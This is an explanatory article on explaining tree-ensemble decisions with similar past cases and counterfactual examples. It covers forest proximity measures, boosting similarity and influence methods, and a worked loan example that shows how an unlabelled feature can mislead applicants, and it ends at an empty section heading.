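# Similar and counterfactual examples as explanations of tree-ensemble decisions, and how features without meaning mislead readers

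## Tree ensembles, their features and explanations by example

A tree ensemble is a statistical model that combines the outputs of many decision trees. Lenders use tree ensembles to predict which borrowers will default, and phone companies use them to predict which customers will leave. Ecologists, doctors and traffic planners use them too. The models tend to be accurate but hard to interpret. One common way to explain a single decision is to show an example, either a similar past case or a changed version of the case in question that the model would have decided differently.

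Examples are appealing because people can compare two cases without knowing statistics. But each case is a row of features, the input values that the model uses, and many features mean little to people who did not build the model. Suppose a loan applicant learns that the lender would have approved her if a score called x12 had been 0.36 instead of 0.31. That may be true, but it is hard to see what she could do with it.

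### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of tests, called splits, that each compare one feature with a threshold, such as whether an applicant's monthly debt payments are at most 35% of income. Cases that meet the condition go down one branch and the rest go down the other, where further splits may follow. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds the tree's output, such as "approve" or "refuse". Since every case ends in exactly one leaf, the tree divides the space of possible cases into non-overlapping boxes, with one output per box. *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) describes how the popular CART method (classification and regression trees) finds these boxes. At every step, it compares how much each possible split on each feature would add to predictive performance and chooses the best one.

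A tree's output changes abruptly at thresholds, which matters for explanations. If a tree splits at 35%, an applicant who reduces her debt payments from 40% of income to 36% doesn't change the output, but it flips once she goes below 35%. Trees also use only the order of the values. If an analyst replaces every income with its logarithm, a tree can still divide the training cases the same way, at a different threshold. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared models across some 3,000 datasets in *OmniTabBench*, and they credit this reliance on order for how well boosted trees handle skewed data.

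A single deep tree usually overfits, meaning that it follows accidents of the training data and does worse on new cases. A random forest evens out these accidents by combining many trees, each grown on a different random sample of the training cases, with only a random selection of features available at each split. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) defines the forest as a collection of tree classifiers h(x, Θ₁), h(x, Θ₂) and so on, where x is the case to classify and each Θ is an independent draw of the randomness behind one tree. Each tree casts one vote for a class, and the class with the most votes is the forest's decision.

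Gradient boosting grows its trees one after another and fits each new tree to reduce the error that the earlier ones leave. The leaves hold numbers instead of votes. To score a case, the model finds the case's leaf in every tree and adds up the values:

F(x) = b + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

Here b is a starting value, K is the number of trees, and v₁(x) is the value in the leaf that x reaches in the first tree. For a yes-or-no decision, the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−F)), usually turns the sum F into a probability, and the lender picks a cut-off. Suppose b is 0 and three trees contribute +0.1, +0.2 and −0.5 towards approval. The sum is −0.2 and the probability is about 0.45, so a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 refuses. A majority vote of the trees would have led to approval, because two of the three contributions are positive.

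Boosting became well known through contests. Chen and Guestrin's *XGBoost* (2016) describes one of the best-known implementations and reports that every top-ten team in the 2015 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, used the software. Tabular foundation models now rival boosting. These are neural networks that are trained in advance on large numbers of tables, mostly synthetic, and then predict from a new table without further training. On 14 loan-default datasets, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found that the newest of them narrowly beat the best boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.764 against 0.750. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. *Beyond IID* (2026) found that tree-based and conventional deep learning models still outperformed foundation models on very large datasets and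 on cases from groups absent in training, such as a new hospital.

A reader can follow one small tree from top to leaf, but an ensemble is much harder to follow. Jiang and colleagues ran their boosted models at the default setting of 100 trees, and a random forest typically has many deep trees. Haddouchi and Berrado call it "complicated, if not impossible" to understand such a model by going through its trees one at a time, and they review 59 papers that try other ways of understanding it.

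### From raw record to feature

Before a tree can split on anything, someone has to turn the raw record (the original data about a case) into features. A bank customer's raw record might consist of an application form, a payment history and a long list of transactions. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a machine-learning study of retail banking, lists typical features: balances, counts, ratios, lags (the value of something a few months earlier) and numerical codes for categories. Some of these are much closer to the raw record than others.

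A ratio divides one entry by another. Someone who pays 1,200 a month on debts out of a monthly income of 3,000 has a debt ratio of 0.40, and so does someone who pays 2,400 out of 6,000. Most people can understand the ratio, but they can't recover the amounts from it.

A one-hot code replaces a category with a set of yes-or-no features, one for each possible value. "Employment: self-employed" becomes employed = 0, self-employed = 1, retired = 0. Exactly one of the three must be 1. They are linked features, meaning that they come from the same raw data and cannot change independently of each other.

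Standardising a value subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, z = (x − mean)/(standard deviation), so 0 stands for an average case and 1 for a case one standard deviation above average. Component scores combine many standardised features into a few weighted sums. Principal component analysis, a common technique for making them, chooses the weights so that the sums keep as much of the variation in the data as possible. Each score has the form w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ, so many different histories can produce the same score.

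In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) apply these steps to a public dataset about Roosevelt National Forest, where each case is a patch of ground 30 metres square. Their result for one patch is as follows.

| Step | Original entry | Resulting feature |
|---|---|---|
| Bins of equal width | Elevation 3,179 m | Medium (2,525–3,192 m) |
| Standardising | Elevation 3,179 m | 0.784 |
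| One-hot code | Wilderness area: Comanche Peak | Rawah false, Neota false, Comanche Peak true, Cache la Poudre false |
| Principal components | Several entries at once | −1.965 and 2.265 |

A reader who knows the average and the standard deviation can convert a standardised value back to its original units. Judging from the values that Zytek and colleagues print, one unit is about 280 metres, so 0.784 means roughly 220 metres above the average patch. The −1.965 is much worse, because on its own it cannot be converted back into any property of the ground.

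Standardising features has no effect on a tree, since only the order of the values matters. Teams sometimes do it anyway, probably because they like to use one data pipeline for several kinds of model. Baesens and colleagues standardise the numerical features for every method except the foundation models, including boosted trees. They also compress any dataset with more than 99 remaining features into at most 99 principal components (one of their datasets, on microfinance, starts with 2,986 features). This is a reasonable way to keep a benchmark comparison fair, but a lender that copied the pipeline for a dataset of that size could describe its model's decisions directly only in terms of numbered components.

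### An invented loan decision

A small case makes this easier to follow. The lender, the model and the applicants are all invented. The model uses three features:

- r, monthly debt payments divided by income
- m, months since the last missed payment
- x12, an unlabelled score built from account activity

The name x12 comes from Zytek and colleagues, who give it to a made-up feature that predicts well and that no user can read. The ensemble is a forest of three trees:

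- Tree 1 approves if r is at most 0.35.
- Tree 2 approves if m is above 12. Otherwise it approves only if x12 is above 0.35.
- Tree 3 approves if x12 is above 0.35. Otherwise it approves only if r is at most 0.30.

Two votes of three decide. Ana has just applied; Ben and Cara applied earlier.

| Applicant | r | m | x12 | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.40 | 7 | 0.31 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refused, 0 to 3 |
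| Ben | 0.55 | 3 | 0.10 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refused, 0 to 3 |
| Cara | 0.39 | 8 | 0.36 | refuse | approve | approve | approved, 2 to 1 |

Ana's r of 0.40 is above Tree 1's threshold of 0.35, so Tree 1 outputs a refusal. In Tree 2, her m of 7 is not above 12, so she goes to the second split. Her x12 of 0.31 is below the threshold of 0.35 there, so Tree 2 also outputs a refusal. In Tree 3, her x12 is below the threshold at the first split and her r is above the threshold of 0.30 at the second, so Tree 3 outputs a refusal too.

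Cara's file looks almost the same as Ana's. Her debt ratio is 0.01 lower and her last missed payment was one month earlier, but only her x12 crosses a threshold. At 0.36, it is just high enough for approval in Trees 2 and 3, so she gets the loan despite a rejection in Tree 1. The difference in outcome between Ana and Cara therefore comes entirely from x12, a score without a label.

Ben is worse off than Ana on both features that have a plain meaning, and his x12 is much lower, yet he gets the same vote. He also ends in the same leaf as Ana in all three trees, and some measures of similarity count shared leaves as a sign that two cases are alike.

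With three trees, the rules are short enough for the lender to print, so nobody really needs an example. A hundred deep trees have too many rules to print usefully.

### Similar and counterfactual examples, and their readers

Ana's application is the query case, the case whose decision needs explaining. A similar example is a past case that some measure puts close to it. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a design framework for explanations to people without technical training, defines similar examples as the instances at the smallest distance from the query case, whatever the model predicts for them. A counterfactual example is also as close as possible to the query case, but the model must decide it differently. In an example from *EUCA*, a model classes a patient as diabetic. The counterfactual example is a patient with the same or similar features, except for a lower blood sugar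 level, whom the model classes as healthy.

The lender could show Ana a similar past applicant, Ben, who was also refused. It could also change x12 to 0.36 in Ana's file, leave the rest alone and report that this version gets two votes. Cara is an example of both kinds, because she is a real applicant with a file close to Ana's but was approved. If no approved applicant is closer, she is Ana's nearest unlike neighbour, and the lender can use her as a counterfactual example instead of making one up.

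A tree ensemble produces neither similar nor counterfactual examples when it makes a prediction. *RowNet* (2026) proposes a neural network that looks up comparable property listings, and contrasts it with boosted trees, which route a row through many partitions and sum the leaf values without explicitly retrieving comparable past rows. So someone has to choose a measure of closeness or a search procedure afterwards, and that choice is open to argument. The lender can check a counterfactual example directly by running the changed file through the model and seeing whether the decision flips. There is no equally simple check on whether Ben is "similar" to Ana, because the model didn't compare her with him when it made its decision about her.

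Who the example is for matters as much as how the lender finds it. Zytek and colleagues group people by what they want from an explanation. Developers build and test the model and mostly want it to perform well. Decision makers, such as loan officers, use its output in their work and usually have no background in machine learning. Impacted users, the people the decision affects, seldom have that background either and often do not know the field. They may want to understand the decision or argue against it. The other two groups are theorists and ethicists. Zytek and colleagues based these groups on five projects, ranging from child-welfare screening to satellite monitoring. They dealt mostly with decision makers in those projects, so the grouping is probably a better guide to the loan officer's needs than to Ana's.

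Jin and colleagues recommend similar examples for verifying a decision, and counterfactual examples for telling near-identical cases apart or changing the outcome. To verify a refusal, a loan officer can look at several past applicants like Ana and judge whether it fits the pattern. Two people can also have different purposes for the same prediction. In an illustration from Jin and colleagues, a house seller wants to know how to raise the model's valuation, while the estate agent wants to know why it differs from her own.

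A developer might use the comparison between Ana and Cara to debug the model, and the missing label would be a minor inconvenience at most. One applicant got a loan and the other did not because of a gap of 0.05 in x12, so the developer has good reason to look up the formula, recompute both scores and check whether the threshold makes sense.

Ana may want to contest the refusal, and Haddouchi and Berrado mention the ability to contest decisions as one reason why regulated fields require models that people can interpret. To contest it, she has to find an error. The m of 7 gives her a date to compare with her bank statements, and if the lender has recorded a missed payment that never happened, she can say so. Or she may accept the decision and look for recourse, meaning steps she can take to get a different one. Paying off debt lowers r. Waiting raises m, although in her case waiting alone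 would change only Tree 2's vote. She can't check x12 or act on it unless the lender tells her which account activity goes into the score and how.

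## How similar past cases are chosen

To show Ana a similar past applicant, the lender needs a rule for measuring how similar two files are. Some rules compare the feature values directly, while others count how often two files end in the same leaves of the ensemble's trees. These two kinds of rule can pick different applicants, as they do in Ana's case.

### Distance between feature values

The simplest rule takes the difference on each feature and adds the differences up. The trouble is that the units then decide the result. Ana and Ben differ by 4 on months since a missed payment and by only 0.15 on the debt ratio, although 15% of income is a big gap and four months is a modest one. Analysts therefore usually divide each difference by the feature's spread, a measure of how much applicants typically vary, such as the standard deviation:

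d(a, b) = w₁|a₁ − b₁|/s₁ + w₂|a₂ − b₂|/s₂ + … + wₙ|aₙ − bₙ|/sₙ

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two applicants' values on the first feature, s₁ is its spread, and w₁ is a weight that the analyst can raise to make the feature count for more. Euclidean (straight-line) distance squares the differences, adds them, and takes the square root, so one large difference counts for more than several small ones.

Suppose all the weights are 1 and the spreads are 0.10 for r, 12 for m and 0.50 for x12.

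| Feature | Ana to Ben | Ana to Cara |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.15/0.10 = 1.50 | 0.01/0.10 = 0.10 |
| m | 4/12 = 0.33 | 1/12 = 0.08 |
| x12 | 0.21/0.50 = 0.42 | 0.05/0.50 = 0.10 |
| Sum | 2.25 | 0.28 |

Cara is much closer to Ana than Ben is. Changing the spreads or weights can't reverse this, because she is closer on every feature. Usually, though, the choice of spreads and weights does matter. If Cara's last missed payment had been 40 months ago, Ben would be closer with a spread of 12 for m, but Cara would be with a spread of 24.

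Categories are harder to compare than numbers because subtracting "self-employed" from "employed" is meaningless. A common solution is to count a match as 0 and a mismatch as 1. But if the lender has one-hot encoded employment, an employed and a self-employed applicant differ in two columns, so the same difference counts twice. Other linked features cause the same problem. If five features come from the overdraft history, that history counts five times.

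*Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (Yampolsky, Desai and colleagues, 2024) lists the handling of scale and categories among the weaknesses of Euclidean distance. Another problem is that the distance does not depend on the model, so it includes features that the forest never splits on, unless someone gives them a weight of zero.

### Shared leaves

Forest proximity gets its measure of similarity from the model itself. In Breiman's original version, it is the share of trees in which two cases end in the same leaf:

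p(i, j) = (number of trees in which i and j share a leaf) / T

T is the number of trees. Ana and Ben share a leaf in all three trees, so their proximity is 3/3. Ana and Cara share a leaf only in Tree 1, where both have a debt ratio above 0.35, so their proximity is 1/3. By this measure, Ben is the nearest past applicant to Ana. If we define distance as 1 − p, his distance from her is zero.

Measuring similarity by shared leaves has two advantages. Units don't matter, because a case's leaf depends only on which side of each threshold its values fall. Features that predict the outcome well also count for more, because the trees are more likely to split on them (Rhodes, Cutler and Moon, 2022, *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*).

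The drawback is that the measure ignores differences between cases in the same leaf. Ben's debt payments take 55% of his income and Ana's take 40%, but no tree in this forest has a threshold between those values. A gap of 0.05 in x12, however, puts Ana and Cara in different leaves in two of the three trees. A forest with hundreds of trees has many different thresholds, which makes the measure smoother. One variant also counts cases in different leaves as partly similar, depending on how many branches lie between them. According to *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels* (Aumon, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), this variant takes a lot of computation and seems to help mostly in small ensembles.

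"Similar" can therefore mean that two applicants' files are alike, as Ana's and Cara's are, or that the forest treats the applicants identically, as it does Ana and Ben. A loan officer who is shown Ben as a similar applicant might object, correctly, that his finances are much worse than Ana's. If the lender only says "here is a similar applicant", she can't tell which meaning is intended.

### Which cases trained which tree

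Versions of forest proximity differ mainly in how they treat the training data. A random forest usually grows each tree on a bootstrap sample, a set of cases drawn at random from the training data, with replacement, until it is as large as the full training set. Some cases are drawn more than once, and about 37% are not drawn at all. The cases in a tree's sample are in-bag for that tree, and the rest are out-of-bag. To test a forest on its own training data, analysts use out-of-bag predictions, which for each case use only the trees that did not train on it.

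Breiman's original measure ignores this distinction. Rhodes and colleagues explain that classification trees often keep splitting until every leaf contains a single class. In such trees, two in-bag cases from different classes can never share a leaf, so the proximities make the classes look further apart than they are.

Out-of-bag proximity avoids this by using only trees that trained on neither case:

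p_OOB(i, j) = (trees where both are out-of-bag and share a leaf) / (trees where both are out-of-bag)

The widely used randomForest package for R computes this version. But it leaves out the in-bag cases, and *Quantile Regression using Random Forest Proximities* (2024) warns that this may introduce bias, because the in-bag cases produce the forest's predictions.

Rhodes and colleagues propose a third version, called RF-GAP (random forest geometry- and accuracy-preserving proximity). It requires the query case to be out-of-bag and the past case to be in-bag:

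p_GAP(i, j) = (1/|Sᵢ|) × Σ cⱼ(t) × I(j shares i's leaf in tree t) / |Mᵢ(t)|

The sum runs over Sᵢ, the set of trees for which the query case i is out-of-bag. For a new applicant such as Ana, that is every tree. I(…) is 1 if the past case j is in the same leaf as i and 0 otherwise. The count cⱼ(t) is the number of times j appears in the tree's bootstrap sample, and |Mᵢ(t)| is the number of in-bag cases in the leaf, repeats included. Rhodes and colleagues' 2022 text omits cⱼ(t) from the formula, but later papers include it, and it is needed for forests grown on bootstrap samples.

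Suppose Ben and Cara were both in the training data. Ana's leaf holds 50 in-bag cases in Tree 1, 20 in Tree 2 and 10 in Tree 3. Ben appears once in Tree 1's sample, twice in Tree 2's and not at all in Tree 3's. Cara appears once in Tree 1's sample.

- Ben's weight is (1/50 + 2/20 + 0)/3 = 0.04.
- Cara's weight is (1/50 + 0 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.007.

Ben still ranks above Cara, but his score of 3/3 has become a weight of 4%. Sharing a leaf with 20 cases adds more weight than sharing one with 50, and Tree 3 adds none because it was grown without Ben's data.

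RF-GAP has two limitations as a measure of similarity. It isn't symmetric, so Ben's weight for Ana generally differs from Ana's weight for Ben, though an analyst can average the two if a method needs symmetry. It also covers only training cases, and a lender that trains its model on repayment can't include people it refused, because they never had a loan to repay. A refused applicant like Ben could have a weight only if the lender trained the forest on something else, such as loan officers' past decisions.

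Aumon and colleagues show that nearly all of these measures are variants of one formula. For each leaf that the query case and the past case share, the formula multiplies a weight for the query case by a weight for the past case, then adds up the products. Only out-of-bag proximity doesn't quite fit, and they give a close approximation that does. The formula also makes the calculation fast, since a computer needs to look only at pairs of cases that share at least one leaf. On a million cases from a physics dataset, they computed all the RF-GAP weights in under a minute with less than 16 GB of memory.

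However, papers use these names inconsistently. *Supervised Similarity for High-Yield Corporate Bonds with Quantum Cognition Machine Learning* (2025) gives Breiman's original definition as a formula that also divides by the size of the leaf. Aumon and colleagues treat that formula as a separate measure, called KeRF. To interpret a "forest proximity" of 0.04 between two cases, readers need to know which formula produced it.

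### Why RF-GAP weights reproduce the prediction

Suppose a forest predicts a number, such as the share of a loan that a borrower will repay. A single tree predicts the average outcome of the in-bag training cases in the leaf. If there are 20 of them, each contributes 1/20 of its outcome. The forest then averages over the trees, so each training case's total contribution is its outcome multiplied by the average of its shares. That average is exactly the RF-GAP weight:

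prediction for i = p_GAP(i, 1) × y₁ + p_GAP(i, 2) × y₂ + … + p_GAP(i, N) × y_N

Here y₁ is the recorded outcome of the first training case and N is the number of training cases. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A random forest is therefore a kind of nearest-neighbour method that predicts by averaging the outcomes of past cases, with its trees determining each case's weight.

For yes-or-no decisions, Rhodes and colleagues prove that the weighted vote matches the forest's vote when every leaf contains a single class. If the leaves are mixed, the two can disagree. Suppose an applicant reaches three leaves in which 60%, 60% and 10% of the cases were approved. Two trees vote to approve and one to refuse, so the majority approves. But the weighted average is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1)/3 = 0.43, which points to a refusal. *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities*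 (Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by applying the weights to the forest's predicted probability instead of its final class. A lender that uses majority votes and stops its trees early would need to check that the weights still give the same decision as the forest.

Rhodes and colleagues tested the match on 19 public datasets by predicting each case from its neighbours and comparing the error rate with the forest's own. With RF-GAP weights, the two rates were almost identical, and the researchers attribute the small differences to random tie-breaking. With Breiman's original proximities, the error rates in their table differ from the forest's by about 10 percentage points on average for training cases, but only about 3 points for new cases. The figure for new cases is more relevant to Ana, because no tree was trained on her case. For her, the main benefit of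 RF-GAP is that the lender can say exactly how much each past case contributed.

### Whether a few neighbours explain a prediction

The equation holds for the full set of weighted cases, and that set can be very large. Rosaler and colleagues at the asset manager BlackRock trained a forest to predict corporate bond prices from 18 features. For 50 random test cases, it took an average of about 500 neighbours, out of 7,500 training trades, to get close to the forest's prediction. It took more neighbours when they changed the task to predicting only whether the price would rise or fall.

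No reader will go through 500 similar cases, and if those cases shared the weight equally, a display of five would cover only 1% of it. In practice the weight is uneven, and how uneven depends on the case being explained. Rosaler and colleagues describe one wrong prediction in which two training trades counted for far more than any others, and one correct prediction that rested on a large number of trades. Showing two neighbours would have been informative for the wrong prediction but would have left out most of the basis for the correct one.

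A short list can also make a decision look more certain than it was. The predicted class had only 62% of the weight in the wrong prediction and 98% in the correct one, but the five nearest neighbours could easily all belong to the predicted class in both cases.

*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) measured how often the few closest training cases give the same answer as the full set. The models were neural networks that, like forests, predict by weighting training cases, but the results may not hold for forests. On loans from the platform Lending Club, the single closest case matched the full model's answer 96% of the time, and the ten closest matched it 99% of the time. On the Covertype data, even the hundred closest cases matched only 83% of the time. Matching the answer is also a fairly weak test, especially when most cases have the same label, because if nearly all loans are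 repaid, almost any neighbour will match the model's answer.

Another option is to change the model so that it predicts from the short list alone. *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions* (2023) does this by using only the training cases with the highest weights. The explanation is then exact, but ignoring the other cases may reduce accuracy somewhat.

The full set of weights is useful even if nobody reads the individual cases. Rosaler and colleagues used it to estimate how far to trust a prediction, based on the model's errors on the neighbours. The weighted average error on the neighbours was 36.67 for one prediction that turned out far off and 7.23 for an accurate one, compared with 18.27 for the whole training set. More recently, *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) used RF-GAP weights to estimate the uncertainty of individual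 predictions.

### Similarity in boosted trees

*Supervised Similarity for High-Yield Corporate Bonds* notes that leaf-based similarity is much less developed for boosted trees than for random forests. All trees in a random forest count equally, but in a boosted ensemble some trees change the total a lot and others hardly at all, so a plain count of shared leaves can be misleading.

*TREX* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) deals with this by using the leaf values. It describes each case with a list that has one entry for every leaf in the ensemble, which is the leaf's value if the case ends there and 0 if it doesn't. To compare two cases, it multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This kind of measure is called a kernel, and here it equals the sum of the squared values of the leaves the two cases share.

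In the earlier boosting example, three trees contributed +0.1, +0.2 and −0.5. A past case that shares only the first two leaves with the query case scores 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and one that shares only the third leaf scores 0.5² = 0.25. The kernel ranks the second case as more similar because it shares the leaf with the largest effect on the decision, whereas counting shared leaves would rank the first case higher.

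TREX then fits a second, simpler model that imitates the ensemble and makes its predictions from this kernel. The contribution of training case i to the prediction for a query case q is

αᵢ × ŷᵢ × k(i, q)

where k is the similarity, ŷᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class that the ensemble predicts for case i, and αᵢ is a weight that the simpler model learns for it. This is a representer method, so called because a result known as the representer theorem guarantees that such models can be written as a weighted sum over training cases. The contributions are exact for the imitation and only approximate for the original ensemble.

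Brophy and Lowd tested TREX on a census dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They kept 98 of the 17-year-olds in the training data and falsely labelled 83 of them as high earners. The model then predicted a high income for a 17-year-old in the test data. TREX showed a cluster of training cases, including 97 of the 98 teenagers, that were very similar to the test case and pushed the model strongly towards that prediction. From this cluster, a developer would know where to look for the mistake.

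### Similar is not the same as influential

In the census example, the most similar cases were also the ones responsible for the error, but similarity and influence are different. Two cases are similar in the leaf-based sense if the trained model sends them to the same leaves. A training case is influential if removing it or changing its label would change the prediction. An applicant from last week can match Ana exactly and have no influence on her prediction, because the lender trained the model before he applied.

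With boosting, a case can also influence a prediction without ever sharing a leaf with the query case. For example, suppose there are four training cases with outcomes y₁ to y₄ and two boosted trees, each of which adds its full correction. The first tree groups case 1 with case 2, and case 3 with case 4. The second groups case 1 with case 3, and case 2 with case 4.

After the first tree, the prediction for case 1 is (y₁ + y₂)/2. The remaining errors are (y₁ − y₂)/2 for case 1 and (y₃ − y₄)/2 for case 3. The second tree adds the average of these two errors, and the final prediction for case 1 is

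¾y₁ + ¼y₂ + ¼y₃ − ¼y₄

Case 4 never shares a leaf with case 1, but it has a weight of −¼. A higher y₄ raises the first tree's estimate for case 3, which lowers the error that case 3 contributes to case 1's estimate in the second tree.

*AXIL* (Geertsema and Lu, 2023) shows how to compute such weights exactly for boosted models that minimise squared error. Each weight is how much the prediction would change if one training outcome rose by one unit and the trees kept the same structure. Aumon and colleagues argue that these weights are better understood as influence than as closeness, partly because they can be negative. The method doesn't extend to boosted classifiers trained with log-loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan.

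In practice, similarity is a decent rough guide to influence, as long as the labels are taken into account. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) compared eight ways of ranking training cases on 22 datasets. In one test, the researchers removed up to 2% of the training cases, starting with the highest-ranked, and retrained the model to measure how much worse it did on a given query case. BoostIn, which follows a training case's effect on the shared leaves through each step of boosting, was among the best methods in most of the tests. A ranking based only on leaf similarity, counted as positive for cases with the same label and negative for the others, correlated well with BoostIn and TREX. It even beat BoostIn when the researchers changed the labels of the top cases instead of removing them.

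Leave-one-out retraining, the most literal test of influence, removes one case, trains the model again and records the change. It reliably found the single most influential case but was barely better than chance at choosing a group. On average, removing its top two cases had less effect than removing only the top one. Brophy and colleagues attribute this to the trees' structure, which can change when a single case is removed. A lender should therefore be careful about telling Ana that certain past loans "led to" her refusal, even if it has retrained the model to check.

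### The nearest unlike neighbour

Similar examples can also show how a different decision looks. The nearest unlike neighbour is the past case closest to the query case among those that received the other decision:

NUN(q) = the past case x with the smallest d(x, q) among those where f(x) ≠ f(q)

Here q is the query case, f is the model's decision and d is the distance the lender has chosen. Yampolsky and colleagues note that researchers first thought of counterfactual examples in this way, before they developed methods that generate new cases. The condition should use the model's decision, not the recorded outcome, because a past borrower who repaid in full but whom the model would refuse doesn't show Ana what an approved file looks like.

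Cara is Ana's nearest unlike neighbour among these applicants by either measure, since Ben, like Ana, was refused. Cara's proximity to Ana, 1/3, is also the highest any approved applicant could have. All three trees voted to refuse Ana, and cases that share a leaf get the same vote. Approval needs two votes, so an approved applicant must fall in a different leaf from Ana in at least two trees.

The same reasoning applies to larger forests. If 90 of 100 trees vote to refuse someone, an approved applicant needs at least 51 approvals and so can share at most 59 leaves with that person. A large leaf-based distance to the nearest unlike neighbour may therefore reflect only a lopsided vote, even if an approved applicant has almost the same file.

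### The BlackRock study of 2024

Yampolsky and colleagues, also at BlackRock, used forest proximities to find four kinds of example. Prototypes are typical members of a class, and critics are cases the prototypes represent badly. Counterfactuals are the query case's nearest neighbours with a different label. Semi-factuals are the most distant cases that still have the same label as the query case. They are meant to show that the result would stay the same even if a lot were different.

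The printed formula for counterfactuals contains a mistake. Its condition is y(x) = y(q), so a developer who copied it would get the closest case with the same label as the query. The condition should be y(x) ≠ y(q), because the accompanying text specifies a different label.

The study used five datasets, covering diabetes (393 rows), blood alcohol (2,002 rows), German credit, images of handwritten 4s and 9s, and 4,002 investment funds in three categories. To test the prototypes, the researchers gave each test case the class of its nearest prototype and computed the F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's members that a method finds with the share of cases it assigns to that class that belong there. The table shows the average scores across the datasets for two ways of choosing prototypes.

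| Measure of similarity | K-medoids | High-density points |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.683 | 0.694 |
| Original proximity | 0.778 | 0.766 |
| Out-of-bag proximity | 0.757 | 0.755 |
| RF-GAP | 0.780 | 0.776 |

All the forest proximities beat Euclidean distance, mostly because of the funds, where the proximities scored about 0.56 and Euclidean distance scored 0.33 to 0.38. On the images, all four measures did about equally well. These results are good evidence for using the trees to measure similarity. RF-GAP had the best averages, but its lead over Breiman's original measure is only 0.002 with one method and 0.010 with the other, which is weak evidence for preferring one version of proximity over another.

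For counterfactuals and semi-factuals, the researchers also measured other properties, including distance from the query case, the number of features that differ, distance from other training cases and stability under small changes. The semi-factuals were further from the query than the counterfactuals on every dataset, as expected, because the method selects the furthest semi-factual and the nearest counterfactual. It is unclear how meaningful "furthest" is with RF-GAP, because cases that never share a relevant leaf with the query all have a weight of 0 and a distance of 1, so a large part of the training set can tie as the furthest.

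The results on differing features matter more for someone like Ana. The study reports sparsity, defined as 1 divided by the number of features that differ. Counterfactuals averaged 0.135 on the diabetes data and 0.118 on German credit, or roughly seven or eight differing features. On the blood alcohol data they averaged 0.384, or between two and three. The funds score of 0.018 would mean 55 differing features, which is hard to reconcile with a dataset of 14 numerical and 2 categorical variables.

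Yampolsky and colleagues interpret these scores as a sign that small changes are enough to flip a prediction. But if a real past applicant differs from Ana in eight ways, she can't tell from that example which of the eight mattered. Cara differs from Ana in three ways, and only one of them affects any tree's vote. The researchers don't report how counterfactuals chosen by Euclidean distance compare with those chosen by RF-GAP, and they didn't test any of the examples on readers.

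## How the smallest decision-reversing change is computed

A lender can change Ana's file as little as possible until the model approves it, then compare the two versions. This comparison is cleaner than the one between Ana and Cara. The changed file describes a made-up applicant, and finding it is a mathematical search problem.

### The problem and Ana's answer

In symbols, the task is:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = approve

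Here x is Ana's file, x′ is the changed version, f is the model's decision and d is a distance. Suppose the lender uses the same distance as before, which divides each difference by the feature's spread (0.10 for r, 12 for m and 0.50 for x12) and adds the results. Researchers often call this total the cost of the change. The lender records r and x12 to two decimal places and m in whole months.

Ana needs two votes out of three. Three changes get her there without altering anything unnecessarily:

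| Change | Trees that approve | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| x12 from 0.31 to 0.36 | 2 and 3 | 0.05/0.50 = 0.10 |
| r from 0.40 to 0.30 | 1 and 3 | 0.10/0.10 = 1.00 |
| r from 0.40 to 0.35 and m from 7 to 13 | 1 and 2 | 0.05/0.10 + 6/12 = 1.00 |

The search therefore returns a change to x12, the one feature that Ana can't read. This is the correct solution to the problem as stated, because the change is a tenth the size of the next smallest. The lender would have to give x12 a weight above 10 before either of the other changes counted as smaller. The made-up file is also closer to Ana's than Cara's is, at a distance of 0.10 against 0.28.

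"Cost" is a slightly misleading word for this distance, because a change of a tenth of a feature's spread counts as small even if the applicant cannot make it.

### Why the best point lies at the edge of a box

Each tree divides the space of possible applicants into boxes. If we lay all the trees' boxes over each other, we get smaller boxes in which every tree's output is constant, so the ensemble's output is constant too. Ana's forest has two thresholds for r (0.30 and 0.35), one for m (12) and one for x12 (0.35), which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 small boxes. Neighbouring boxes with the same decision can often merge. Here, the whole approved area fits into three boxes:

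- x12 above 0.35
- x12 at most 0.35, and r at most 0.30
- x12 at most 0.35, r above 0.30 but at most 0.35, and m above 12

The distance from Ana to a box is the sum of what each feature adds. A feature adds nothing if her value is already in the box's range, and otherwise adds the gap to the nearest edge. The closest point in a box therefore leaves each feature either unchanged or just past a threshold, since moving further in adds distance without changing the decision. The distances to the three boxes are the three values in the table.

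This structure rules out a popular search technique. For a neural network, a program can calculate the gradient, which gives the direction where a small change to the input would most raise the chance of approval. The program takes a small step that way and repeats. Blanchart (2021) points out in *An exact counterfactual-example-based approach to tree-ensemble models interpretability* that in a tree ensemble, the gradient is zero inside each box and doesn't exist at the edges. If Ana's r falls from 0.40 to 0.36, she still gets no votes, so small steps don't show the program that 0.30 would be enough.

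Checking every box works for three features, but a realistic model has too many boxes. With 20 features and ten thresholds on each, there are 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰. According to *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking* (2017), the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Practical methods either return an answer that may not be the closest or use the structure of the trees to skip most of the boxes.

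### Feature tweaking

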